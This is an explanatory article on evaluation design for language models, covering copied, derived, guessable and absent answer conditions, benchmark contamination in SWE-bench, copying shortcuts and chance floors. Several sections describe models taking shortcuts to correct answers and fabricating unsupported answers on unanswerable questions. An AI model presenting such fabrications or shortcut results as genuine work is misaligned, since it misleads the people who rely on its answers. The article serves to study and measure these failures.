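# Knowability controls in model evaluation: tasks whose answers are copied, derived, guessable or absent

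## What a correct answer can show, and the four conditions

Knowability controls are test conditions that help show how a subject reached a correct answer. An evaluator asks matched versions of one question and changes only how the answer is available. The answer may be stated in the text the subject reads, be calculable from that text, be one of a few likely options, or be unavailable. AI evaluators need these controls because a benchmark score only counts correct answers, and a correct answer shows an ability only if the subject could not have reached it in an easier way.

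The subject is the system being tested, usually a large language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a text. It can also be an agent (a model that works through a task in steps and calls tools such as a calculator), a judge model that grades other models' answers, or a decoder that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Knowability means whether and how the subject could get the answer from what it has been given or has learned. A ladder is a set of matched tasks that range from one whose answer is stated outright to one whose answer is impossible to know.

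The idea is older than computing, and psychologists who study animals and infants use it routinely. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a write-up of her NeurIPS 2025 lecture, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asks AI researchers to adopt these psychologists' habit of designing control experiments for every alternative strategy that could produce the same behaviour. She considers this perhaps the most important principle of evaluation and thinks AI research largely ignores it.

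### Why one correct answer fits several explanations

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, describe a problem that asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root of the number, which is about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates together until one set matched. The answer was right, but the model had found it by local search instead of the number-theoretic derivation the problem was meant to call for.

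Across the frontier models they tested, Ren and colleagues put between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers credited as correct in this class, which covers guesses, searches, enumerations, and recalled answers with a quick check. The range depends on an automatic judge that reads the written solutions and often misclassifies them. On 300 solutions labelled by experts, its labels matched theirs 75.4% of the time, and it detected 61% of the shortcuts. These figures imply that about a third of its flags fell on solutions the experts had called clean. The experts' labels are also open to dispute. Prime factorisation is unique, so the search for the six primes does settle the answer, and whether it counts as cheating depends on what the problem was for.

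Knowability controls avoid some of that dispute because they don't rely on the written solution. They change the task so that the easier way to get the answer works in one version but not in another.

Wrong answers are ambiguous too. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared two ways of testing whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. One asks the model in a prompt which word comes next, and the other reads off the probability it assigns to the right word. The prompt also requires the model to interpret a question, which is unrelated to prediction. Scores were lower under the heavier demands, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training. A failed item may therefore reflect the format of the test, so a good ladder has to guard against misleading failures as well as easy successes.

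### The four conditions

A subject can draw on three stores: its context, its earlier output and its weights. The context is everything in its current input. Earlier output is text that the subject or a tool produced earlier in the same episode. This text is often in the context too, but we list it separately because it has a different origin. The weights are the numbers set by training, and they hold what the model has learned. For each question, the evaluator checks whether any one store contains the answer outright and, if none does, whether the stores determine it together.

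Suppose an evaluator asks a model for a locker code. In the **copied condition**, the context includes the answer, for example in the note "the locker code is 4271", and the model only has to repeat it.

In the **derived condition**, the context or earlier output determines the answer but doesn't state it, so the subject must compute it. Here the note gives the code as 3,850 plus 421, and the string 4271 appears nowhere. The weights have to supply the procedure for addition, though they need not hold this particular sum.

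In the **guessable condition**, the subject can't determine the answer, but guesses often succeed because there are few plausible answers or some are much likelier than others. The note gives only the range of the code, a digit from 1 to 4. If the evaluator drew the digit at random, a subject with no other information will be right 25% of the time. This is the floor, the score that a strategy without the tested ability would reach.

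In the **absent condition**, nothing available to the subject determines the answer, and a correct guess is very unlikely or earns no credit as knowledge. For example, a note may mention a four-digit code without giving any of the digits. If the evaluator drew the code at random, any guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, even if the subject favours certain numbers. The chance of at least one correct guess in a hundred independent trials is about 1%, so if one occurs, the evaluator should check for a leak.

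| Condition | Is the answer stated? | Do the available stores fix it? | Locker version | What a correct answer supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | Yes | Yes | "The code is 4271" | Finding and repeating text |
| Derived | No | Yes | 3,850 plus 421 | Computing, if recall and guessing are ruled out |
| Guessable | No | No | An unstated digit from 1 to 4 | Nothing, unless the rate exceeds the floor |
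| Absent | No | No | An unstated four-digit number | A leak, or rare luck |

The conditions describe what information is available, regardless of the subject's skill. A subject that cannot add will fail the sum, but the sum still belongs to the derived condition.

A task's condition can also change during an episode, even if the wording of the question stays the same. Suppose an agent calls a tool, the tool returns 3,850, and one step later the agent reads the note "the code is 421 more than the number you just received". The code is now derived, because the agent can add 421 to the tool's output. If the evaluator deletes that output before the agent reads the note, the agent can no longer work out the code, and the task becomes absent (provided the missing number could have been almost anything). If instead the agent works out the sum, writes "4271" in its notes, and meets the question again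 ten steps later, the answer is now copied.

### Abstention and fabrication

When nothing fixes the answer, a subject should abstain, which means declining to answer because the answer cannot be known. Fabrication is asserting a specific answer that nothing available supports. A subject that states "the code is 4271" in the absent condition has fabricated, even if that code happens to open the locker. In the guessable condition, a subject can also name a digit and mark it as a one-in-four guess, which asserts nothing beyond the evidence.

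A test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions has four possible outcomes. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) calls them true commitment (answering an answerable question), true abstention (declining an unanswerable one), false abstention (declining an answerable one) and false commitment (giving an unsupported answer). *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses 100 factual questions and 100 about such things as nonexistent people and fictional diseases, and asks the model either to answer correctly or to abstain. A program that declined every question would be right on 100 of the 200, and so would a program that knew all the facts but never declined. Always declining is a degenerate strategy, a fixed rule that needs no understanding of the question. The evaluator needs all four counts because a single total cannot distinguish these two programs.

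A model can fabricate an answer even when its internal state contains some sign that the question is unanswerable. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* used each model's state at the end of the input to compute a margin between answering and declining. Averaged over 30 pairings of model and dataset, the margin ranked an answerable and an unanswerable question in the right order about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, yet the models still gave unsupported answers. Instructions can make a model abstain more often. When Ren and colleagues told a model to avoid shortcuts and allowed it to abstain on a set of hard mathematics problems, its abstention rate rose from zero to 27.3% and its accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%. The rate of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell much less, from 41.2% to 35.2%, but this drop shows that the instruction also suppressed some good work.

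### Recall, and what "absent" has to mean

A model may also recall an answer stored in its weights during training. The context does not show that this has happened, so an evaluator who looks only at the prompt will mistake a recalled answer for a derived one. If the prompt does not determine the answer, the model's success will seem impossible.

SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, consists of 2,294 real problem reports from public software projects. For each one, the model must write a code change that passes tests it does not see. Anyone gathering training data can collect both the projects and the original repairs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the 500-problem Verified subset. One problem can be passed only by code that uses a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem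 statement does not explicitly require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" of the Django framework, and the parameter did first appear in Django 4.1. The name came from the model's weights, since nothing in the context determined it. On another problem, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the original repair from the task's identifier alone, including the altered pattern and the line numbers.

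OpenAI found its clearest examples by searching for them, using a second model that had up to fifteen turns per problem to draw out stored details. These examples show that recall happens, but not how often. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the rate. They revealed each problem description to four models piece by piece, withheld all project files, and had human experts look for specific information in the responses that the prompt had not yet supplied. The experts found such information for every model on more than 65% of the Verified problems. That figure includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows the project could sometimes infer from the description. Recall of actual lines of the repair or details of the tests is stronger evidence, and every model showed it on more than 18% of the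 problems.

Chen and colleagues then rewrote the problem statements, renamed and reordered the code, and altered its local form while keeping its behaviour the same. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. On problems created after the models' release, the same treatment left success rates intact, which is good evidence that the rewriting had removed familiar cues and had not just made the work harder. (It did make the agents take more steps on both sets.)

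Deleting the evidence from the prompt is therefore not enough to create the absent condition. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested four frontier models on six benchmarks of questions about images, but withheld the images. The models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy with the images. Some questions included helpful text, and a model can also use general knowledge or a sense of which answers are common. An answer is absent only if it is missing from the context, earlier output and the weights, and the remaining clues do not narrow it down to a likely guess. A code for the locker meets this requirement if it was drawn at random after training, but may not if it once appeared on a public web page.

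A model may also recall the answer in the derived condition. Almost any model's training data contains "2 plus 2" with its answer many times, so a correct 4 is poor evidence that the model did the addition. The sum of 3,850 and 421 is a better item because the model is less likely to have memorized it.

### The copying explanation

The copying explanation for a correct answer is that the subject repeated it from visible text, without having computed it, known it or read it from an internal state. This explanation is often true. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an analysis by Aleithan and colleagues of 251 code changes that an agent running GPT-4 had submitted to SWE-bench. In 32.67% of the cases, the problem report already included the complete solution, so the benchmark was unintentionally testing those problems in the copied condition.

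More correct answers in the copied condition are not evidence against this account. Suppose an evaluator is weighing two hypotheses: the model can add, or it can only repeat strings that it finds. If either kind of model would answer correctly 95% of the time when the note states 4271, each correct answer multiplies the odds between the hypotheses by 0.95/0.95, or 1, so even a thousand of them leave the odds unchanged. When the note instead gives 3,850 and 421 to be added, the adder still succeeds 95% of the time, while the repeater offers one of those two numbers and gives 4271 only about once in a thousand attempts. One correct answer then multiplies the odds in favor of the adder by 950. These figures are invented, but a correct answer is evidence whenever the two hypotheses predict different success rates.

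The prediction is even more specific if copying leads to a particular wrong answer. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) builds such items from made-up words. Each prompt defines word endings for four features, shows three of the four possible combinations, and asks for the missing one on a new stem. In one item, the definitions give "wug-or-nak", while copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um". The evaluator can then tell from the wrong answer that the model copied, whereas an ordinary error would not reveal its cause.

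Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and they can copy the answer from that text. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) looked at three small models on arithmetic and found that the final answer matched the last number in the written reasoning 96–97% of the time. The match held even when that number was wrong. But the Qwen model could finish some of the calculations when there was no answer to copy. With the reasoning cut off just before the correct answer first appeared, so that only intermediate steps remained, it scored 29 percentage points higher than the 10.6% it reached with no reasoning at all. Copying therefore weakens the evidence that a model has an ability, but doesn't show that the model lacks it.

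The same alternative explanation applies to measurements inside a model. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a value from a model's activations, and its success may suggest that the model computed that value. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) found that every word or digit he varied in a question, even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence, left a detectable trace at the position where the answer begins. A probe that seems to read a computed sum may therefore be reading the two numbers that were added. On a larger scale, a decoder could reconstruct the input text from the activations, a process called text inversion, and answer from that text alone.

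The copied condition is still useful. A subject that repeats a stated code has shown that it can read the note, understand the question and reply in the required form. If it then fails on the sum, the evaluator can conclude that many of the auxiliary demands that Hu and Frank describe did not cause the failure.

### Clever Hans

The best-known precedent for knowability controls is the case of a horse called Hans, who drew crowds in Germany in 1904 by tapping out answers to questions in arithmetic, reading and music. A board of inquiry found no trickery by his owner, Wilhelm von Osten. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then settled the matter with trials under two conditions, which he describes in *Clever Hans*. In "procedure with knowledge", the questioner knew the answer, and in "procedure without knowledge", nobody present did. Pfungst alternated the two so that fatigue or a strange setting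 could not explain why Hans failed when nobody knew the answer.

| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 correct | 8% of 49 correct |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The addition test closely resembles the locker with the sum. Von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so each man knew only his own number and only the horse had been given both. The two numbers determined the sum, but nobody stated it. When the experimenters repeated each test knowing the result, the horse could also get the answer from them, and the score rose from 3 to 29. Pfungst had noted beforehand that correct answers when the experimenters didn't know the sum would have ended the inquiry in the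 horse's favour.

The second route was visual. After asking a question, the questioner involuntarily bent forward a little, and Hans began to tap. At the right count, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Pfungst used large blinders to test whether Hans relied on sight. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not.

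The trials also show how easily a leak can spoil the condition meant to exclude the answer. When Hans was asked for the weekdays of 14 dates, he got four right, and his keeper, who was standing by, turned out to know those four. An earlier, smaller pair of blinders had let the horse see round the edge. Wearing them, he was right in 24% of the 25 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 72% of the 39 trials in which nobody could be sure. Counting the doubtful trials as blind, as von Osten did, raises the score for blind trials to about 53%.

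## Building the copied and the derived conditions

Evaluators build the copied condition first, because every harder task requires the same reading and formatting. They then build the derived condition, where most of the work is removing ways for a subject to get the answer without doing the computation.

### The copied condition

The evaluator writes one sentence that contains the answer and places it in a longer text. The answer should appear only once. Otherwise, a subject could pass by returning the most frequent number in the text, without connecting the question to the sentence. The text also needs other candidate answers of the same kind. If it contains only one four-digit number, a subject can return it without reading the question.

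The position of the sentence containing the answer should vary from item to item. Suppose each text lists four codes and the right one always comes last. A subject that repeats the last code will score 100%. If the right code appears equally often in each position, the same strategy will score 25%.

The evaluator also varies how closely the question's wording matches the sentence. "Mira's badge number is 4118" and "What is Mira's badge number?" share most of their words, so a subject can find the matching words and return whatever follows them. "Which digits are on Mira's pass?" shares only the name. NoLiMa, a long-context benchmark from 2025, includes a text in which a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The subject has to know from its weights that the opera house is in Dresden, which makes the item derived. To keep the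 condition purely copied, the evaluator should go no further than synonyms. The difference in score between close and loose wording then shows how much the subject relies on matching words.

Experimenters use the term positive control for a test that should succeed whenever the equipment works, and the copied condition plays this part on the ladder. Take a model that scores 60% in the derived condition. If it scores 96% in the copied condition, reading and formatting cost it little, and most of its failures probably come from the computation. If it scores only 62% in the copied condition, nearly all of its failures could come from reading. Assuming that both conditions are equally hard to read, and that reading and computing fail independently, the model computes correctly on 0.60/0.62, or 97%, of the items it has read. With the better copied score, the figure is 0.60/0.96, or 63%. The same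 derived score thus fits a good calculator and a mediocre one. (These scores are invented.)

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, used a copied task as a control. They measured how long a row of identical symbols a model can count, then tested whether doing a second task at the same time shortened that limit. Because a second task also lengthens the prompt, which might hurt by itself, they ran controls of matched length, including a grid puzzle with its answer printed in the prompt. Under the controls, two models could still count rows 0.90 to 1.03 times as long as usual. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to follow a chain of pointers instead, its limit fell to 0.67 of the usual length, so the extra text alone cannot explain the fall. Gemini 3.7 Flash's largest drop, to 0.81, looked like a real effect without the control, but Dai and Fan could not distinguish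 it statistically from the matched control at 0.91.

### Where copying itself breaks down

A positive control has to be easy, but models can fail to copy long strings. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to reproduce strings exactly. Some strings were 128 to about 4,000 symbols long and used only two distinct symbols. Others were lists of 200 to 500 measurements, which the models had to rewrite as a Python list. All fit easily within the models' context. Accuracy fell for every model as the strings grew longer, often to well below 50%.

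Wen and colleagues ran these tests in June 2026, with written reasoning switched off for the DeepSeek and Qwen models and set low for Gemini. The results therefore reflect the models' quick replies more than what they could do with time to check their work.

Repetition also makes copying harder. In another test, Wen and colleagues built strings of 1,000 symbols by repeating a block of four to ten symbols and flipping some at random. The three models tested did worst on the most regular strings, which a person would find easiest. Wen and colleagues suspect that models copy partly by position and partly by context. To copy by context, a model finds the place in the source that resembles the last few symbols it has written and continues from there. In a repetitive string, many places look alike, so the model can easily continue from the wrong one.

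They support this account by changing how a model tracks position. They trained two versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, one with the standard method and one with a method that gives each symbol a row and a column number. After training on copying, the standard version copied none of the longest strings in one of the repetitive tests, while the row-and-column version copied 87.3% of them.

Dai and Fan found a similar limit when they asked two models to copy a row of identical items. Both copied exactly up to a few hundred items and then began to make errors. Each model lost count at a shorter length than this limit. Between the two lengths, a model passes the copied condition but fails the derived one, so an evaluator can't blame the miscount on an inability to reproduce the row.

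This matters when the answer is a long file path, a table of settings or a list of readings, but not when it is a single name or a four-digit code. For long answers, the evaluator should make the copied answer as long and as repetitive as the derived one. Otherwise, a model that seems unable to compute the answer may only be having trouble writing out a long string.

### Inventing names and searching for the answer

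To build the derived condition, an evaluator invents names so that the subject cannot recall the answer, checks that the answer does not appear in the context, and chooses items on which copying and computing give different answers. The evaluator then varies the number of steps and checks that the subject needs each intermediate value.

*From Copying to Composition* uses made-up words to prevent models from answering by recall. The program that writes the prompts builds each word stem from one of 36 openings, nine vowels and 22 closings, giving 7,128 possible stems. It also draws four new endings for each prompt from a list of 30. An ending that means "many" in one prompt may mean "small" in the next, so memorizing earlier prompts would not help a model.

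Evaluators can test for recall by removing the needed information from the prompt and asking the question anyway. *From Copying to Composition* includes a version in Southern Quechua, a real language whose endings may have appeared in a model's training data. When the prompt contained only a heading and the question, all models but one chose the right form out of four at a rate consistent with the 25% expected by chance. The exception, OLMo-2 13B, reached 31%, and the study excluded it from the comparison between models. No model wrote a correct form unaided on any of the 320 items.

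Unusual spellings can hurt a language model's performance. The model reads text in chunks called tokens, and the boundaries between tokens may not match the boundaries between meaningful parts of a word. When each Quechua ending formed its own token, four Qwen models ranked the right form first on 83% to 100% of the items. In ordinary spelling, where tokens often straddle the boundary, the largest of the four did so on 42%, and eight of the models in the study did so on 10% or less. An evaluator should therefore use the same invented words in the copied condition, to check that the model can handle them at all.

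Next, a program searches for the answer in everything the subject can read, including tool output and the subject's own earlier text. It should look for variants such as "4,271" and the number written in words. The options in a multiple-choice test always include the answer, which gives the subject something to match, so asking for a written answer is safer.

Searching the context for the whole answer misses answers that the subject can mostly copy. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LINGOLY-TOO*, adapt puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. One puzzle asks for "your iguana" (with a plural "your") in Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua. The context gives "kahma" for iguana, and the right answer is "kahmanama". Claude Opus 4.1 answered "kahmana", with the wrong form of the possessive in the wrong place. Partial credit for shared letters would give this answer a high score, and even "kahma"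 matches five of the nine letters. Khouja and colleagues therefore accept only exact answers.

### Items on which copying and computing disagree

The evaluator should next look for items on which copying gives a specific wrong answer. The prompt behind the "wug" item in *From Copying to Composition* supplies the endings and the three complete words in this table:

| | one (-um) | many (-nak) |
|---|---|---|
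| **small (-il)** | gib-il-um | vok-il-nak |
| **big (-or)** | zud-or-um | wug-? |

The rule gives "wug-or-nak". The nearest example is "zud-or-um", because it is also "big", and copying its endings gives "wug-or-um". Both answers have the right stem, shape and first ending. They differ only in the second ending, for which the model has to use the word "many" in the question.

The study compares these two answers using a copying score, which is the probability a model gives the copied form divided by the combined probability it gives both forms. If a model gives 6% to "wug-or-um" and 2% to "wug-or-nak", its copying score is 6/8, or 0.75. The study also measures how often the model gives the right form a higher probability than every other combination of endings, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. It also measures how often the model writes the right form when given no candidates.

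Of the 17 models, six had copying scores of 0.70 or more, eight had scores of 0.30 or less, and three fell in between. A selection shows the range:

| Model | Copying score | Right form ranks first of four | Writes the right form | Writes the copied form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.91 | 3% | 1% | 13% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% | 47% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.50 | 34% | 6% | 5% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% | 4% |
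| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% | 0% |

Pythia 12B was wrong 97% of the time, and nearly half of its replies were the copied form. An ordinary test would record only the error rate. The much smaller Qwen3 1.7B mostly follows the rule, so size alone does not explain the difference between the two models.

OLMo-2 7B prefers the right form on 69% of the prompts but writes it on only 30%. The gap suggests that the model can recognize an answer but not construct it, though some of the gap may reflect trouble with the format, since only 63% of its replies contained exactly one of the two endings. The models tested have at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the results illustrate how the test works but provide little evidence about whether today's leading models would copy.

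A score far below chance is a sign of copying. Guessing would put the right form first on 25% of the prompts, but Pythia 410M did so on only 3%. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports the same sign in a simpler task. A model has to finish a sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John then hands somebody a drink. The right next word is "Mary", while copying the name that appears twice gives "John". Early in training, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters ranked the right name above the wrong one on only 31.7% of such sentences, compared with 50% for guessing, even though it was getting better at predicting text in general. Its scores later rose to near-perfect. Nine other training runs of the same size also dipped below chance.

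Dahiya and Blondin then traced the wrong preference to a set of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one position in the text to another. When they replaced these heads' output with an average from other sentences, the preference shifted towards the right name. When they changed the name the heads were reading, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name. These results are direct evidence that copying contributed to the errors.

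Making the repeated name correct in half of the sentences would have hidden the effect. A model with the same preference might then have scored about 32% on one half and 68% on the other, and its total of 50% would have looked like guessing.

### Removing the example that invites copying

An evaluator can delete lines from a prompt to see which ones the answer depends on. With the full wug-style prompt, Pythia 1.4B typically favoured the copied form by about 8 to 1. After *From Copying to Composition* removed the two lines containing the nearest example, the model favoured the right form by about 3 to 1. Removing two unrelated lines of the same length instead left the preference for the copied form at about 9 to 1. The reversal therefore came from removing the nearest example rather than from shortening the prompt.

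Preferring the right form to one particular wrong form is much easier than producing it, so the model's preference doesn't show that it could already apply the rule and was merely distracted by the example. In an experiment on another small model, SmolLM2-360M, further training with a penalty stopped ten copying heads from attending to the nearest ending, but that model still never wrote the right form. A derived condition should therefore include versions with and without the misleading example. A subject that fails only when the example is present is probably distracted by it, while one that fails in both versions may lack the ability.

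A model may also succeed because it has practised the format. *From Copying to Composition* continued training SmolLM2-1.7B on text of which 3% had the same form as the test but used different invented words. The model's copying score fell from 0.82 to nearly zero within the first 50 million tokens, and by the end of training it wrote the right form almost every time. Five larger models given similar training also mastered the task, but they did not reliably improve on outside tests of combining rules. A high score on a familiar format may therefore reflect a narrow skill, and an evaluator should test the same computation in a second format before claiming a broader one.

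### Varying the number of steps

A derived task should come in versions with different numbers of steps, because more steps usually make the computation harder but leave many shortcuts just as easy. A subject that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will answer 95% of one-step items correctly, 81% of four-step items and 60% of ten-step items. A subject that scores 60% at every length is probably not doing the intended computation.

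Accuracy can fall more abruptly than independent errors would predict. In Dai and Fan's counting task, each symbol adds one to a total that appears nowhere in the context. They define a model's limit as the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. Across 205 models, the median limit was 50 symbols and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 answered correctly at nearly every length up to 317 symbols and then failed within a narrow range of lengths. If independent errors in counting individual symbols had reduced its accuracy to 50% at 317 symbols, its accuracy would already have fallen to about 71% at half that length.

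Because the drop is so sharp, a test at a single length can mislead. Claude Fable 5 would seem able to count if tested only at 250 symbols and unable to if tested only at 400. The symbols also matter, since one leading model counted to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs did. An evaluator should therefore keep the format constant while changing the number of steps.

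A subject that writes down each intermediate value can copy it at the next step, so written reasoning turns a long derivation into a series of short ones. Dai and Fan argue that this does not work for a row of identical symbols, because nothing shows which symbol a written note refers to. Their results fit the argument. Across 77 models they ran with reasoning on and off, the median change in the counting limit was zero. But three models could do tasks with nameable intermediate values, such as following a chain of pointers, at loads up to several times their counting limits.

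### Checking that the subject needs each step

A question can appear to need two steps when one is enough. Suppose a text states that Orla Venn works at the Tarrow mill and that the Tarrow mill is in Quillby, and the question asks which town Orla Venn works in. The subject is supposed to find the mill and then the town. But if Quillby is the only town in the text, the subject can answer without finding the mill.

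The evaluator can add three more workers, each with a different mill in a different town, and shuffle the sentences. A subject that ignores the mills and picks a town at random will then be right 25% of the time. To make the test stricter, the evaluator can write a second version in which Orla Venn and another worker exchange mills and everything else stays the same. The right town changes, but a subject that ignores the mills and follows a fixed rule will name the same town both times, so it can be right at most once. If the evaluator gives credit only when both answers are right, that subject scores zero and a random guesser earns credit 1 time in 16, or about 6%.

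Questions about real facts allow a subtler shortcut. For example, a question might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is supposed to work out the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But it may have seen the actress's name near "United States" so often that it gives the right country without working out the year. Sohee Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, removed questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in training. The models had to answer without writing down the middle step. When that step was a country, the best models succeeded on about 80% of the questions whose separate facts they knew, but when it was a year, they succeeded on about 5%. Two-step ability seems to depend heavily on the kind of fact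 in the middle, and a single average over many kinds would hide this.

For tasks with fixed rules, a program can check exactly which inputs matter. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bot that handles proposed changes to software. Each day the bot receives two signals, whether the tests pass and whether a reviewer approves. On the first day both are positive, and the change proceeds to review. If either had been negative, the bot would have put the change on hold, so both signals mattered. On the second day both are negative and the bot puts the change on hold, but it would have done so whatever the signals were, because the rules allow only one move from review. A question about the second day's outcome therefore appears to require reading two more signals than it does.

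The program searches for the smallest set of inputs that determines the outcome whatever the other inputs are. Two yes-or-no signals a day give 4 combinations for one day and 1,024 for five days, so the program can try them all when episodes are short.

An evaluator should not leave this check to a language model. When Holzer and colleagues asked DeepSeek R1 to trace such systems forward, it got 96.0% of the steps right. But when they asked which inputs had been necessary, it named exactly the right set on only 32.1% of the steps where any input mattered. Strict scoring may explain part of the gap, since one superfluous input makes the whole set wrong and an unreadable reply counts as an error. Still, superfluous inputs were the typical mistake, accounting for over 94% of the wrong steps among leading models that ran without extended reasoning. A model that vets test items would probably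 approve many in which some steps are unnecessary for reaching the answer.

Holzer and colleagues also use a visibility test, in which they hide more and more of the system's rule table to find out whether a model works with the system or merely retrieves entries from the description. Hiding an entry prevents the outcome from being derived only if the episode uses that entry and the rest of the text doesn't reveal it. The item then becomes guessable if there are few possible outcomes. If the episode never uses the entry, the item stays derived. An evaluator should separate the items that needed a hidden entry from those that didn't, because a model can be expected to keep its score on the latter.

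### Rewriting problems that models may know

Inventing every problem takes a lot of work, and evaluators often want to keep the difficulty of an established test. They can instead rewrite the test's problems so that the reasoning stays the same but stored knowledge no longer helps, as Chen and colleagues did with the code in SWE-bench.

*LINGOLY-TOO* does this for 82 Linguistics Olympiad problems. Each problem gives words or phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new ones. Students don't need to know the language, but a large language model may already know a lot about it. Khouja and colleagues therefore respell the language by replacing its letters consistently, in up to six ways per problem, and remove clues such as its name and where people speak it.

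Swapping letters at random could make the problem unsolvable. In Turkish, the suffix meaning "without" is "-siz" after the vowels e and i, "-suz" after o and u, and has two other forms after the remaining pairs. A solver can discover the rule because the vowels in each pair behave alike, so the respelling may swap whole pairs but must not split them. Experts wrote such rules for every problem, and two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad confirmed on a sample that solvers could still reach the answers by the same reasoning.

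The best score among the 15 models fell from about 0.59 on the original problems to 0.48, by GPT-5, on the respelled ones. To see whether recall could explain the drop, Khouja and colleagues removed the information that solvers need and asked the questions anyway. GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions. It could, for instance, translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without any examples. Respelling reduced the share it could answer without the information to 2%.

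Knowledge of the languages explains the drop better than memorization of the problems, since scores fell by a similar amount on five problems from the 2025 competition that were still unpublished. The largest losses also fit this explanation. Averaged over the respellings, scores fell by 59 percentage points on a Japanese problem and a Finnish one, and by 57 on an Italian one. On the harder problems, the loss tended to grow with the number of people who speak the language.

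However, some of the loss is unrelated to recall. Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people either the original or the respelled version of six easier problems. Scores were 5.7 points lower on the respelled versions, probably because the spellings looked strange. On the same problems, the models' average fell by 8.6 points, and the average for models that reason at length before answering fell by 5.8. Strange spelling could account for all of the reasoning models' loss on these problems. An evaluator who attributes every lost point to recall will overstate how much the models recalled.

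Respellings of the same problem also vary in difficulty, and a few even raised scores, so one rewrite per problem is not enough. Counting only the worst respelling of each question lowers GPT-5's score from 0.48 to 0.29. That drop suggests unreliable reasoning, but occasional random errors would also produce a drop, because they pull the lowest of several scores below their average.

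## Building the guessable condition and measuring its floor

An evaluator can build the guessable condition by deleting facts from a derived item, such as the question about Orla Venn and the other three mill workers. Deleting all four sentences that place the workers at their mills leaves the subject with four towns and no way to choose between them. If the evaluator deletes only the sentence that names Venn's mill, the subject can still find it by elimination, because the text places the other three workers.

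The evaluator can then judge how much of the score on the derived items could come from guessing. If a model names the right town in 60% of those items, the result is good against a floor of 25% but weak against a floor of 50%.

### Why the floor is often above one in the number of options

Picking at random averages 25% here, but other strategies do better if some answers are right more often than others. Suppose the evaluator uses the same four towns in every item, and Quillby is the right answer in 50% of items, Dunmere and Harrowick in 20% each, and Pellford in 10%.

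| Strategy | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a town at random | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| Name each town as often as it is right | 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² | 0.34 |
| Always name Quillby | 0.5 | 0.50 |

A subject new to the test hasn't seen how often each town is the answer, but it may have learned similar frequencies from similar items or share the habits of whoever chose the answers. The safe floor is therefore 0.50. The evaluator can lower it to 0.25 by making each town the answer equally often.

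*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), which tests whether models recognize emotion in speech, adds a floor based on how often the subject gives each answer. The evaluator multiplies that frequency by how often it is the correct answer, then adds up the products. If a subject names Quillby 70% of the time and each other town 10% of the time, this floor is 0.35 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.01, or 0.40. If that subject scored 0.42, its preference for Quillby would explain nearly all of the score.

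Answer frequencies can also be skewed within one type of question. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found examples in two tests of spatial understanding, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench. In VSI-Bench, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while a bookcase is never the correct answer in the 42 that include one. A subject that always picks the books will be right on 94% of those 64 questions without looking at a picture. The evaluator should therefore calculate the floor separately for each type of question.

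### Correcting a score for guessing

Suppose a subject knows the answers to a share *s* of the items and guesses on the rest, where its guesses succeed at the floor rate *g*. Its accuracy *a* is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*. Solving for *s* gives the corrected score:

*s* = (*a* − *g*)/(1 − *g*)

An accuracy of 0.70 becomes 0.20/0.50 = 0.40 with a floor of 0.50, and 0.45/0.75 = 0.60 with a floor of 0.25.

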